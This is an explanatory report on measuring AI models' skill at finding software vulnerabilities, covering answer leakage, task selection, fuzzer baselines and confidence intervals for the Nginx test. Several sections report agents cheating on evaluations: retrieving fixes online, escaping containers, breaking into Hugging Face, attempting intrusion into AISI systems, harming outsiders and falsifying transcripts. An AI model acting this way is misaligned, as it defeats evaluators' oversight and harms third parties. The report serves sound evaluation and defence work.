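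Newer tests give agents a shell to run commands, and often a network connection. Running the 14 Nginx tasks that way would reopen almost every route by which the answers can leak. The organisers' public release contains the answers, so a tester who copied all of it into the agent's workspace would give them to the agent. If the tester copied only the source code, an agent with internet access could still download the rest.

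Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, use an invented test called BrokenBench to illustrate another problem. Its agents look for vulnerabilities in C programs inside containers, which are isolated environments on a larger machine, and the answers are stored outside. One agent escapes through a weakness in the container system and reads all the answers without analysing any of the programs. If the programs are well made and the test environment is ordinary, escaping may be easier than finding the vulnerabilities. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the environment must be more secure than the software under test.

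### What happens to scores when testers close the routes

The most detailed figures come from software repair. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. A language model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the agent had worked out each repair or retrieved it. It judged that the agent had retrieved the repair in 63% of the successful runs. The agent found the repair on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the version history in 9%.

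Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

This drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. The model succeeded with a retrieved repair on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%). If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without the leak. An audit of transcripts therefore shows how often an agent took a shortcut, but a sealed rerun is needed to measure how much the shortcut raised the score. The rerun may slightly exaggerate the effect, since a closed network also blocks legitimate help such as documentation.

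Leaks can also change which model looks better. These are four of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test that covers several programming languages:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

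Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, comes second of the four in the standard environment and last in the sealed one. Opus 4.6 hardly changes.

Cursor promotes its own private test, so it has an interest in casting doubt on public ones. But its own model had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. Some of the effect arose because Cursor's copies of the tests predated a correction that removed later changes from SWE-bench's version history.

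Amazon researchers Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that SWE-bench Pro's version history leaks answers, raising scores by up to 6.9 percentage points. The effect was largest for Opus 4.6, which fell from 57.45% to 50.58% without the later history. Cursor measured a drop of less than one point for the same model, even though it also blocked internet access.

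The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to use their tools many times, for example by setting a target of 50 or more. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Testers therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting the leakage someone else measured under different conditions.

Two tests from other fields also suggest that answers can leak in through the network. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of game programming, agents solved more of the tasks taken from public projects with network access than without it. In the DoGBench audit, agents retrieved the original change from the web in 31% of runs, although the test's makers had disguised the project's identity.

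CAISI reported far lower figures, with successful solution contamination in 0.3% of its Cybench runs and 0.1% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, another version of SWE-bench. These figures are lower bounds, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by looking up Cybench solutions, and both were among the newest models in the sample. Cursor's results also suggest that the problem grew with newer Claude models, though less so with OpenAI's.

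The evidence is thinner for crash tests. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lists seven results on CyberGym's main task with the network condition for each, but the condition is "unknown" for three of them, including the highest (95.6%). OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 solved 64.9% with the network blocked and 83.5% with it open, but the open-network run also had extra instructions for submitting answers, which could account for much of the gain. NVIDIA's agent solved 86.8% with the same model and the network blocked, so a high CyberGym score doesn't require internet access.

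### Agents that attack the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). How far a score can be trusted therefore depends on how secure the systems around the test are, including the scoring software.

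Milder attempts to cheat are common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently try more often, so AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

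Impossible tasks contributed to the problems in both the OpenAI and AISI tests. Many of the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. In AISI's most striking case, a misconfigured task had no solution, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Testers can remove this cause by confirming that a known input solves each task, which they should do anyway to check the scoring.

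### Controls and their costs

Cutting off the internet is the simplest control, but agents also use it legitimately. In CAISI's tests, they mostly used it to install software packages, and in cybersecurity tasks they also consulted documentation. Under CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests therefore run offline, while cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved websites.

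Installing a package can leak the answer. CAISI saw o3 install a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. A tester could offer only packages that predate the fix, but would then have to maintain a frozen collection for each task.

Open internet access can also let agents harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 that had open internet access and some safety filters turned off. During the test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

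Testers can clean the repository by deleting all of its version history or only the part after the bug. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a software engineering test, keeps the earlier history because a real developer could read it. But the earlier history can still reveal the answer. In one case from the study of vulnerability repair tests, the task's description mentioned an older bug. The agent looked up how the developers had fixed that bug and found almost exactly the change it needed. A programmer would have done the same, so the tester has to decide whether using such records is part of the skill being tested.

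Names that could identify the original bug also need to be disguised. DistDebug-Bench removed the later changes and disguised the folder names. In 34 of 1,440 selected attempts, the model still searched for the original report number, but it never found the fix.

Grading should happen where the agent can't reach it. In an early version of the repair study's setup, the agent could read a folder that also held the official fix for the evaluator's use, and its repair came out identical to that fix. BeyondSWE copies the agent's changes into a fresh container before grading them. Crash tests can separate grading easily because the agent's answer is a single input file. The tester keeps the known triggering input and the scoring builds on another machine and accepts only the agent's file. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test that gives agents compiled programs without source code, scores inputs on separate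 builds, controls outside access and, in its attack tasks, has people check how agents obtained their results.

Before releasing a test, its makers can have an agent try to cheat on it. Wang, Li and colleagues built a system that does this, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent tests without solving any tasks. On four tests without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

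The remaining control is to review transcripts, the records of what each agent did. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes a system that gives several language models the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. The system averages the models' confidence, and people check the successful cases it flags. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, which slows them down. Reviewers can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, since the models in AISI's study did not reliably admit to it.

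Even a careful reviewer needs an accurate transcript. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the OpenAI incident. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend monitoring agents with software that runs outside the agents' environment. They also suggest hiding random marker strings in places an honest solver has no reason to read. If one appears in an agent's work, the tester should not trust the score.

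## Which software and which vulnerabilities make a fair test?

A test with no leaks can still mislead if its tasks are badly chosen. If a model triggers every flaw in a set, the model may be very capable, or the flaws may be so easy to trigger that an ordinary fuzzer would have done it too. Flaws written for a test may also differ from those programmers make by accident.

### Three sources of vulnerabilities

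Test makers can plant new flaws in real software, as the AIxCC organisers did with Nginx. They can reuse flaws that developers have already fixed, as CyberGym does. Or they can give a model current software and count the previously unknown flaws it finds.

| Source | New to the model? | Realistic? | Known right answer? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Yes, if written after training | Depends on the author | Yes | Writing each flaw |
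| Historical | Only if published after training | Yes, but limited to flaws someone found | Usually | Rebuilding old software and checking records |
| Previously unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Analysing every crash afterwards |

Planted flaws have the clearest right answer, because whoever wrote the flaw knows where it is and can supply an input that triggers it. They are harder to make realistic. A programmer's mistake often survives because it looks correct, or because two pieces of code that each make sense don't work together, and someone planting a flaw has to imitate this on purpose.

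Historical flaws are real, but a set of them includes only those that somebody found. Every CyberGym flaw came from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer has already triggered each one. CyberGym therefore can't show how well a model handles flaws that fuzzers never find, where a model might be most useful. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, that testing fuzzers on known bugs may favour small improvements on the methods that found those bugs.

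The accuracy of a historical task's right answer also depends on the developers' records. Ding and Wu traced some of CyberGym's inconsistent tasks to developers' notes that named the wrong function or were reused from another change. Of the 205 tasks whose fixed version still contains a matching flaw, 178 had an incomplete fix, and 27 had a description broad enough to cover a different flaw.

Wang and colleagues could automate much of the work of building their tasks because OSS-Fuzz had saved a triggering input for every flaw. Without such saved inputs, building tasks from past flaws takes a lot of manual work. *BountyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, uses 40 flaws in 25 systems for which organisations had paid the people who reported them. For each flaw, the researchers set up the servers and databases, reproduced the attack by hand from the original report, and wrote a repair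 if none existed. They also added checks that the system still worked and reviewed one another's code at every step.

Historical flaws are also becoming training material. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a method for turning public vulnerability records into practice tasks that software can check, and uses these tasks to train OpenAegis, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym with one trial of up to an hour per task. Testers who use historical flaws therefore have to ask whether a model's training included text about those flaws or practice tasks built from them.

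Previously unknown flaws are new and realistic, but nobody has a list of them, so a tester can't tell how many a model missed. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 current projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 such flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws with $m$ in common, their formula estimates the total as

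$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{7 \times 22}{4} = 38.5.$$

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both models probably found the easiest flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With only four flaws in common, the estimate is also very imprecise. The counts show that GPT-5 found more flaws than GPT-4.1, but not whether either model found most of the flaws present.

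Such a test is also hard to repeat, because developers repair the flaws once the researchers report them, and the next model is then tested on different software. Skilled people also have to check the results after the run. The researchers had to analyse 56 crashes by hand to identify GPT-5's 22 flaws.

### How the AIxCC final built its set

To avoid contamination, the AIxCC organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities in the 2025 final, basing them loosely on past flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, a few others were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the tasks.

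The set has 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, and the organisers drew on 24 open-source projects. These range from libexif, which reads the information stored with photographs and has 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has 4.9 million. The vulnerabilities cover 34 types in MITRE's catalogue. Some are memory errors, while others, such as flaws that let a user reach files outside the permitted folder, need different checks.

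The organisers placed 33 of the vulnerabilities anywhere in a project's code, to imitate a full check before a new release. They placed the other 30 within a recent change to the code, to imitate the review of a programmer's latest work. These changes were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so a system had far less to read than in a whole project. Other changes, the longest of which had more than a million lines, contained no planted flaws, so a system could only find flaws in them that the organisers didn't know about.

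The set is less varied than the number of projects suggests. Zhang and colleagues counted the planted vulnerabilities in each project and found none in seven of the 24. Wireshark alone has 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C, and two Java libraries that read PDF and Microsoft Office files have 16 of the 23 in Java. A system can therefore lose a large share of its score because of a technical problem with one project. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this task contributed to the collapse of two finalists' systems.

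The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to trigger. Their notes show that they meant the tasks in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev to test whether systems could repair flaws and recognise duplicates. These three projects contain 21 of the 40 C vulnerabilities, so a success rate for the whole C set combines results on these flaws with results on flaws that were meant to be hard to trigger.

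At least three of the planted flaws were artificial backdoors, code that somebody adds on purpose to let an attacker in. They resembled puzzles from hacking contests and contained the word "flag", which a language model, unlike a fuzzer, can recognise as a sign of planted code. The word reveals where the flaw is, though a system still has to build an input that reaches it. Two of the three backdoors were among the flaws that competing systems triggered and ordinary fuzzing missed, and the label makes those two successes weaker evidence that the systems could find a natural flaw. Test designers can easily remove such labels beforehand.

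### Do planted flaws predict performance on natural ones?

Researchers who compare fuzzers have argued for years about which programs and flaws make a fair test, largely because of LAVA, a 2016 tool that plants flaws automatically. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory when those bytes have a particular value. LAVA-M, the best-known set of these flaws, has 2,265 in four small Unix programs. All but 129 are in `who`, which lists logged-in users.

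*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), in which George Klees and colleagues examine how researchers compare fuzzers, warns that artificial flaws such as LAVA's may not resemble those "in the wild". LAVA's creators had already written that much of their future work would involve making the flaws more realistic. They had also shown that fairly simple techniques could find every flaw in LAVA-M, because the flaws all follow one pattern.

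Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, offered an alternative. They took 118 historical flaws from seven widely used programs and put them back into the current versions by undoing the developers' fixes. They then ran seven fuzzers on these flaws and on LAVA-M, with ten runs of 24 hours on each program. Four of the fuzzers show how much the two sets disagree:

| Fuzzer | LAVA-M flaws triggered | Performance on Magma |
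|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 936 | Similar to AFL on most programs |
| honggfuzz | 825 | One of the two best |
| AFL | 5 | Similar to AFL++ on most programs |
| MOPT-AFL | 3 | One of the two best |

AFL++ did better than MOPT-AFL on LAVA-M, but MOPT-AFL did better on several of the Magma programs and was the most successful fuzzer when the runs lasted seven days. LAVA-M's planted flaws were still of some use for choosing a fuzzer, since honggfuzz did well on both sets. But finding them mostly depended on matching a particular value, and AFL++ and honggfuzz have special features for that. LAVA had also added so much code to `who` that the original program made up only 5.3% of the modified version.

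In a much larger experiment, Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest with planted flaws. The runs took more than 80 years of processor time. The Rode0day programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural flaws. The fuzzers triggered more than 3,000 planted flaws and none of the 50 natural ones.

This result exaggerates the difference, because the fuzzers could realistically have found far fewer than 50 natural flaws. Most of the natural flaws are visible only with AddressSanitizer (ASan), which the researchers had left out because LAVA's flaws crash a program without it. All 17 natural flaws they examined in tcpdump required command-line options that the experiment never used. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural flaws in another program, `file`.

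The locations of the flaws are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues identified the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour and counted the steps from there to each planted flaw. In the three programs with known natural flaws, 172 of the 204 planted flaws were at most one step away. The researchers also analysed two natural flaws in `file` by hand and found that, to reach either one, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the easily reached code.

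Two flaws are a tiny sample, but there is a good reason to expect this pattern. Fuzzers had been running on `file` for years, and developers had presumably fixed the natural flaws near easily reached code, leaving only the harder ones. A planted flaw has not been through this process, however realistic it is. The same applies to Nginx and other heavily tested programs, so a model's success rate on flaws planted in them probably overestimates how often it would trigger the natural flaws that remain.

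Making the planted flaws more complicated helped less than one might expect. Some of the newer Rode0day flaws depend on an equation with three input values, but the fuzzers often set two of these to 0 or 1, which made the equation simple again. Handwritten flaws matter most for Nginx and the AIxCC final, but the experiment included only four, all in one program of 682 lines. They were about as hard to find as the newer automatic ones.

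Bundt and colleagues still defend planting flaws because it makes large tests easier to build. They recommend placing the flaws further from commonly executed code and making them depend on more complex conditions.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and models have different weaknesses from fuzzers. A fuzzer takes longer to reach flaws far from easily reached code, but a model can go straight to any function it is given. LAVA flaws would also be easy for a model because their generated variable names and out-of-place logic stand out in the source code. Handwritten flaws need not have these signs. To find out whether models do equally well on planted and natural flaws, a tester could put both kinds in the same programs, match them by fault type and by how long a fuzzer takes to trigger them, and run the same models on each.

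Putting old flaws into new code, as Magma does, takes fairly little work. Two undergraduates with no experience in software security added over 60 flaws to three programs in one semester. But the original reports may be in a model's training data, in which case the flaws aren't new to it. Undoing a fix also doesn't guarantee that the flaw still works, since later changes may have made it impossible to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues had a working input for only 45% of their flaws. For the rest, a tester couldn't tell whether a model had failed or the task had no solution.

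The flaws also need upkeep. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that 57 of the 138 flaws then in the set could no longer be inserted because the programs had changed. They repaired most of these and dropped 11. CyberGym avoids this work by freezing each program at the version that contained the flaw.

### Comparing models with a fuzzer

A language model's success rate is weak evidence of how difficult the tasks are unless something other than a language model has also tried them. A model's success in triggering a flaw is much more interesting when a fuzzer has failed to trigger it for days than when a fuzzer can do so within minutes, in which case the model saves little effort.

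Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for the AIxCC final. They ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share the inputs they find, on every harness that led to a planted vulnerability. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and a vulnerability counted as found if any of three runs triggered it.

| Result | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing triggered it | 30 | 4 |
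| Only competing systems triggered it | 8 | 14 |
| Neither triggered it | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Fuzzing triggered 75% of the C vulnerabilities and 17% of the Java ones. Zhang and colleagues say it did worse on the Java programs because those programs expect inputs with more complicated rules and came with poorer sample inputs. Many of the Java flaws also make a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

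The high figure for C partly reflects flaws the organisers deliberately made easy. But even if fuzzing triggered all 21 flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, it must also have triggered at least 9 of the other 19. A model that solved 75% of this C set would have triggered no more flaws than a free tool, even if it did much better than weaker models.

Six of the seven competing systems each triggered between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed, 22 different ones in total. These systems combined language models with fuzzers, and most had other tools too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' contribution. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with much of the gain. Three of the teams added little except language models to basic fuzzing, and all three triggered several vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed. The researchers did not rerun any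 system with its language model switched off, which would have tested the model's contribution directly.

Of the 22 vulnerabilities that the systems triggered and fuzzing missed, 15 were in tasks where a recent code change pointed to the flaw. The seven that neither fuzzing nor any system triggered appear to be two in code changes to curl and five in the full code of PDFBox. If so, the systems triggered 15 of the 17 that fuzzing missed in code changes, but only 7 of the 12 that it missed elsewhere. This suggests that knowing where to look helps a model a great deal, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups contain different flaws, and the five in PDFBox were hangs and memory exhaustion that all had to be triggered through a single harness. Running the systems on the same flaws with and without the code change would show how much it helps.

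The fuzzing result is also uncertain. A flaw that fuzzing triggers in one run out of five has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of being missed in all three runs, so fuzzing probably missed some of the 29 by chance. However, the fuzzer had an advantage over the competitors because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to a flaw.

A fuzzer's settings matter as much as a model's scaffold does. One such setting is the dictionary, a list of values for the fuzzer to try in its inputs. In one of Bundt and colleagues' comparisons, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws without a dictionary and 655 with a dictionary of constants taken from the program itself. Almost any model could look good against AFL without one. A comparison between a model and a fuzzer is fair only if the fuzzer has a suitable dictionary, good sample inputs and the right sanitizer.

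Ristea and Mavroudis compare models only with one another, so their paper doesn't show whether o1-preview's 13 successes in Nginx include any that a fuzzer would have missed. Fuzzing might have triggered all 14 vulnerabilities within an hour, in which case the test mainly shows that o1-preview is a slower way to do what existing tools already do. Or it might have triggered only three or four, in which case the result would be strong evidence that the model could add something to existing methods. The competition's semifinal doesn't settle this either, since entries could use fuzzers and language models together.

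Filling this gap would take little work or computing time. The Nginx harnesses already exist, and the test includes a way to patch the other 13 flaws. Patching them matters because an easy flaw can keep stopping the program before a fuzzer reaches a harder one, as happened with the hangs in PDFBox. At Zhang and colleagues' settings, three runs on each of the 14 vulnerabilities would take at most 4,032 core-hours, less than half of what they used on the final's set.

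A tester could also compare a model with a complete AIxCC system. The finalists published their systems, but most depended on the competition's cloud services, which have since shut down. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a framework for running such systems on ordinary machines, with set limits on processor cores, memory and spending on language models. They ported the winning system to this framework and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs. By giving both sides the same limits, a tester could see whether a model with a simple scaffold does as well as a system that a large team spent two years building.

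Magma also shows how a test could measure partial progress. Hazimeh and colleagues added code next to each flaw to record whether an input reached the faulty code and whether it met the conditions for a fault. For one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, every fuzzer reached the faulty code in about ten seconds, but triggering the flaw took up to 20 hours on average. Similar code in the Nginx test would distinguish a model whose input reached the faulty code with the wrong value from one whose input never reached it. The tester would have to leave this extra code out of the version that the model reads, because it would reveal the flaw.

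### Comparing models with people

There is much less evidence on how long people take. Wang and colleagues cite a five-hour estimate from a 2018 study. The experts in that study took considerably longer when a report lacked a usable triggering input, as in CyberGym's main task. But they worked on other vulnerabilities, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of how hard CyberGym is for people. Ristea and Mavroudis report no human times for Nginx.

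BountyBench values flaws by the rewards organisations offered for them, which ranged from $10 to $30,485. Its agents completed repair tasks worth $47,821 in total. The rewards help show how much the organisations cared about the flaws, but they are a poor measure of difficulty, because a serious flaw can be easy to find and a rich company can pay more for the same work. A few large rewards can also dominate the total.

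A better reference would be the time several experienced testers each take on a sample of the tasks, with the same files, feedback and checks as the model. Even ten tasks would help show whether the ones a model fails are also hard for people. The testers' failures should stay in the results, since leaving them out would make the tasks look easier than they are.

### Choosing the tasks

The right tasks depend on the question the test is meant to answer. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. It compares HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym as possible tests and argues that a test should be specific and realistic enough for that situation. By this standard, the Nginx test covers only part of the danger, because it leaves out the search for flaws.

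For most questions about C code, the tasks should come from several projects that differ from one another. Hazimeh and colleagues checked how much programs differed by recording which kinds of processor instructions each one executed. The four LAVA-M programs were very similar, as expected of programs that share a codebase, while OpenSSL differed from most of the others. A simpler precaution is to limit how many tasks can come from one project. In CyberGym, ten of the 188 projects supply nearly 38% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues checked that their conclusions held when they gave the projects more equal weight.

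Input formats should also vary, because a model that writes good web requests may be unable to build a valid image or font file. The Nginx test uses only text, while CyberGym includes binary formats and inputs of varying length. Almost two-thirds of CyberGym's tasks have a known crashing input longer than 100 bytes, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved only about 10% of those. Both models would have scored much higher on a set with only short inputs.

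The flaws should differ in more than the type of error the sanitizer reports. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest looking at how deep in the program a flaw lies, how many input bytes it depends on and how much the program transforms those bytes before they reach it. Two heap overflows can differ widely in all three.

Testers should measure difficulty before they run any model. They could run a well-configured fuzzer ten times on each task, sort the tasks by how often it succeeds, and keep some at every level. Failures on very easy tasks reveal a broken scaffold. Tasks that the fuzzer never solves show whether a model adds anything, as long as a known input proves they can be solved. Zhang, Ji and colleagues found that many agents tied when they received little information about a flaw, and that more information separated them better. They expect the harder conditions to become more useful as agents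 improve, so a test with a wide range of difficulty should stay useful for longer.

Testers should finalise the selection of tasks before any model attempts them. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The tester runs the first model, drops the roughly 50 tasks it solved as too easy, and reports both models' results on the rest. The first model scores 0% and the second about 50%, although neither is better. Filtering out tasks that current models can solve produces a hard test quickly, but it penalises the models whose results were used to filter.

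A tester can keep the task list private and still prove that nobody changed it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list in advance. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list but doesn't reveal what is on it. Some tasks will turn out to be broken during the test. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as broken, apply the same rule to tasks that models passed and tasks they failed, and publish the scores with and without the removed tasks.

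## How much can fourteen vulnerabilities show?

OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities that the AIxCC organisers planted in Nginx. If they had planted a different 14, the model might have triggered all of them or only 11, because chance alone can change a score a lot when there are so few tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible tasks. The model's true success rate is the share of that collection it would solve, and its score estimates that rate. For the Nginx test, the collection might be all the memory errors the organisers could have planted in Nginx, with the faulty files supplied and up to 15 attempts allowed. The organisers didn't draw the 14 vulnerabilities at random, so the calculations below are a best case.

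### The range around each score

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true success rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method starts from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured success rate. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$.

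For 13 out of 14, this gives a range of 79% to 106%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 14 out of 14, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that a perfect score on 14 tasks proves the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems in real results from tests with 15 and 20 questions. In its simulations, the usual 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

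Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small tests with yes-or-no results:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm \dfrac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For o1-preview, $\hat p$ is 13/14 and $n$ is 14, so the middle of the interval is 83.6%, which is closer to 50% than the score is. The interval extends 15.1 percentage points on either side. The table gives the result for several models.

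| Solved | Models | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 14 | o1-preview | 93% | 69% to 99% |
| 10 of 14 | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 45% to 88% |
| 7 of 14 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 5 of 14 | GPT-4o (both versions), Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 16% to 61% |
| 1 of 14 | o1-mini | 7% | 1% to 31% |

The other method Bowyer and colleagues recommend is Bayesian. It starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For o1-preview it gives an interval of 68% to 98%, almost the same as Wilson's method, so the interval is wide because there are few tasks, not because of the formula.

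These intervals account only for chance. In the earlier Nginx test, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2 of the 14, giving an interval of 4% to 40%. It scored 50% after the testers changed the scaffold and the number of attempts.

### Eleven out of 14, or out of 17?

With 14 tasks, each task accounts for about seven percentage points of the success rate, so small counting mistakes matter. In the second version of their paper, Ristea and Mavroudis apparently divided o1-preview's 11 successes by 17 instead of 14, which gives 64.71% instead of 78.57%.

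The wrong denominator also moves the Wilson interval, from 52%–92% down to 41%–83%.

Between the second version and the current one, o1-preview improved from 11 of 14 tasks to 13, or 14 points. The published percentages, 64.71% and 92.86%, make the improvement look like 28 points, but half of that is a division error. Reporting "11 of 14" would have avoided the problem and shown how small the test is.

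### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The intervals for o1-preview (69% to 99%) and GPT-4.5 (27% to 73%) overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the two models could easily be equally good. Comparing only their totals leaves out the fact that both models attempted the same vulnerabilities.

A paired comparison uses it. Tasks that both models solved, or both failed, say nothing about which is better, so the tester sets them aside and looks only at the tasks where one model succeeded and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. When all $d$ disagreements favour the same model, the exact p-value is

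$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d.$$

The factor of 2 is there because an equally one-sided result for the other model would have been just as surprising.

Ristea and Mavroudis publish the result for each vulnerability, which makes this calculation possible. The only vulnerability o1-preview failed on was number 9, a use-after-free in the web code. None of the models in the next table solved it either, so wherever one of them and o1-preview had different results, o1-preview was the one that succeeded.

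| Compared with o1-preview | Solved only by o1-preview | Solved only by the other model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| o1-mini | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |

If every disagreement goes the same way, at least six are needed for a p-value below the customary 0.05. With totals of 13 and 10, the disagreements can only split three to zero, which gives a p-value of 0.25, or four to one, which gives 0.38. The p-value therefore could not have fallen below 0.25 for either o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With totals of 13 and 7, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03, which is what GPT-4.5's results give. If GPT-4.5 had solved number 9 and missed one of those it did solve, the split would have been seven to one and the p-value 0.07.

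Bowyer and colleagues point out that the Bayesian method can estimate how likely it is that one model is better, which is what people usually want to know. Applied to the two totals separately, it gives a probability of about 92% that o1-preview has a higher true rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. I think o1-preview is probably better, but the remaining chance of about 8% is too large to settle the question. A p-value of 0.25, by contrast, does not mean there is a 25% chance that the two models are equally good.

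This calculation makes two of the paper's more surprising results less surprising. The finished o1 solved 9 vulnerabilities, four fewer than its preview, but even if the preview solved all 9 of those too, the p-value would be 0.125, the lowest possible for these totals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved and three more, for a p-value of 0.25. Chance could therefore explain that improvement even if the newer model had not trained on the answers.

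Models with equal totals can also have solved different vulnerabilities. GPT-4.5 and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved seven, six of them the same. GPT-4.5's seventh was in the code for sending email, and Claude's was in the code for fetching it.

### The best of eleven models

The results table covers eleven models, which makes 55 possible pairs. Someone who looks through them for a striking difference has many chances to be misled by luck.

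The Bonferroni correction, a simple precaution, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For 55 pairs the threshold becomes 0.0009, which two models can meet only if they disagree at least 12 times and every disagreement favours the same model. Only o1-preview and o1-mini meet it. If the testers had decided beforehand to compare o1-preview only with each of the other ten models, the threshold would be 0.005, and the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass too. The comparison with GPT-4.5 would not pass in either case. The correction is strict, especially when the comparisons overlap as much as these do, but it shows that firm evidence supports little of the ranking.

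The winner's score also tends to overstate its ability. Suppose eleven equally good models each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task. There is a 64% probability that at least one of them would solve 10 or more of the 14, scoring 71% or higher, and a reader might well take it for the best model. The interval of 69% to 99% for o1-preview does not account for its having come first out of eleven.

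### Running the same test again

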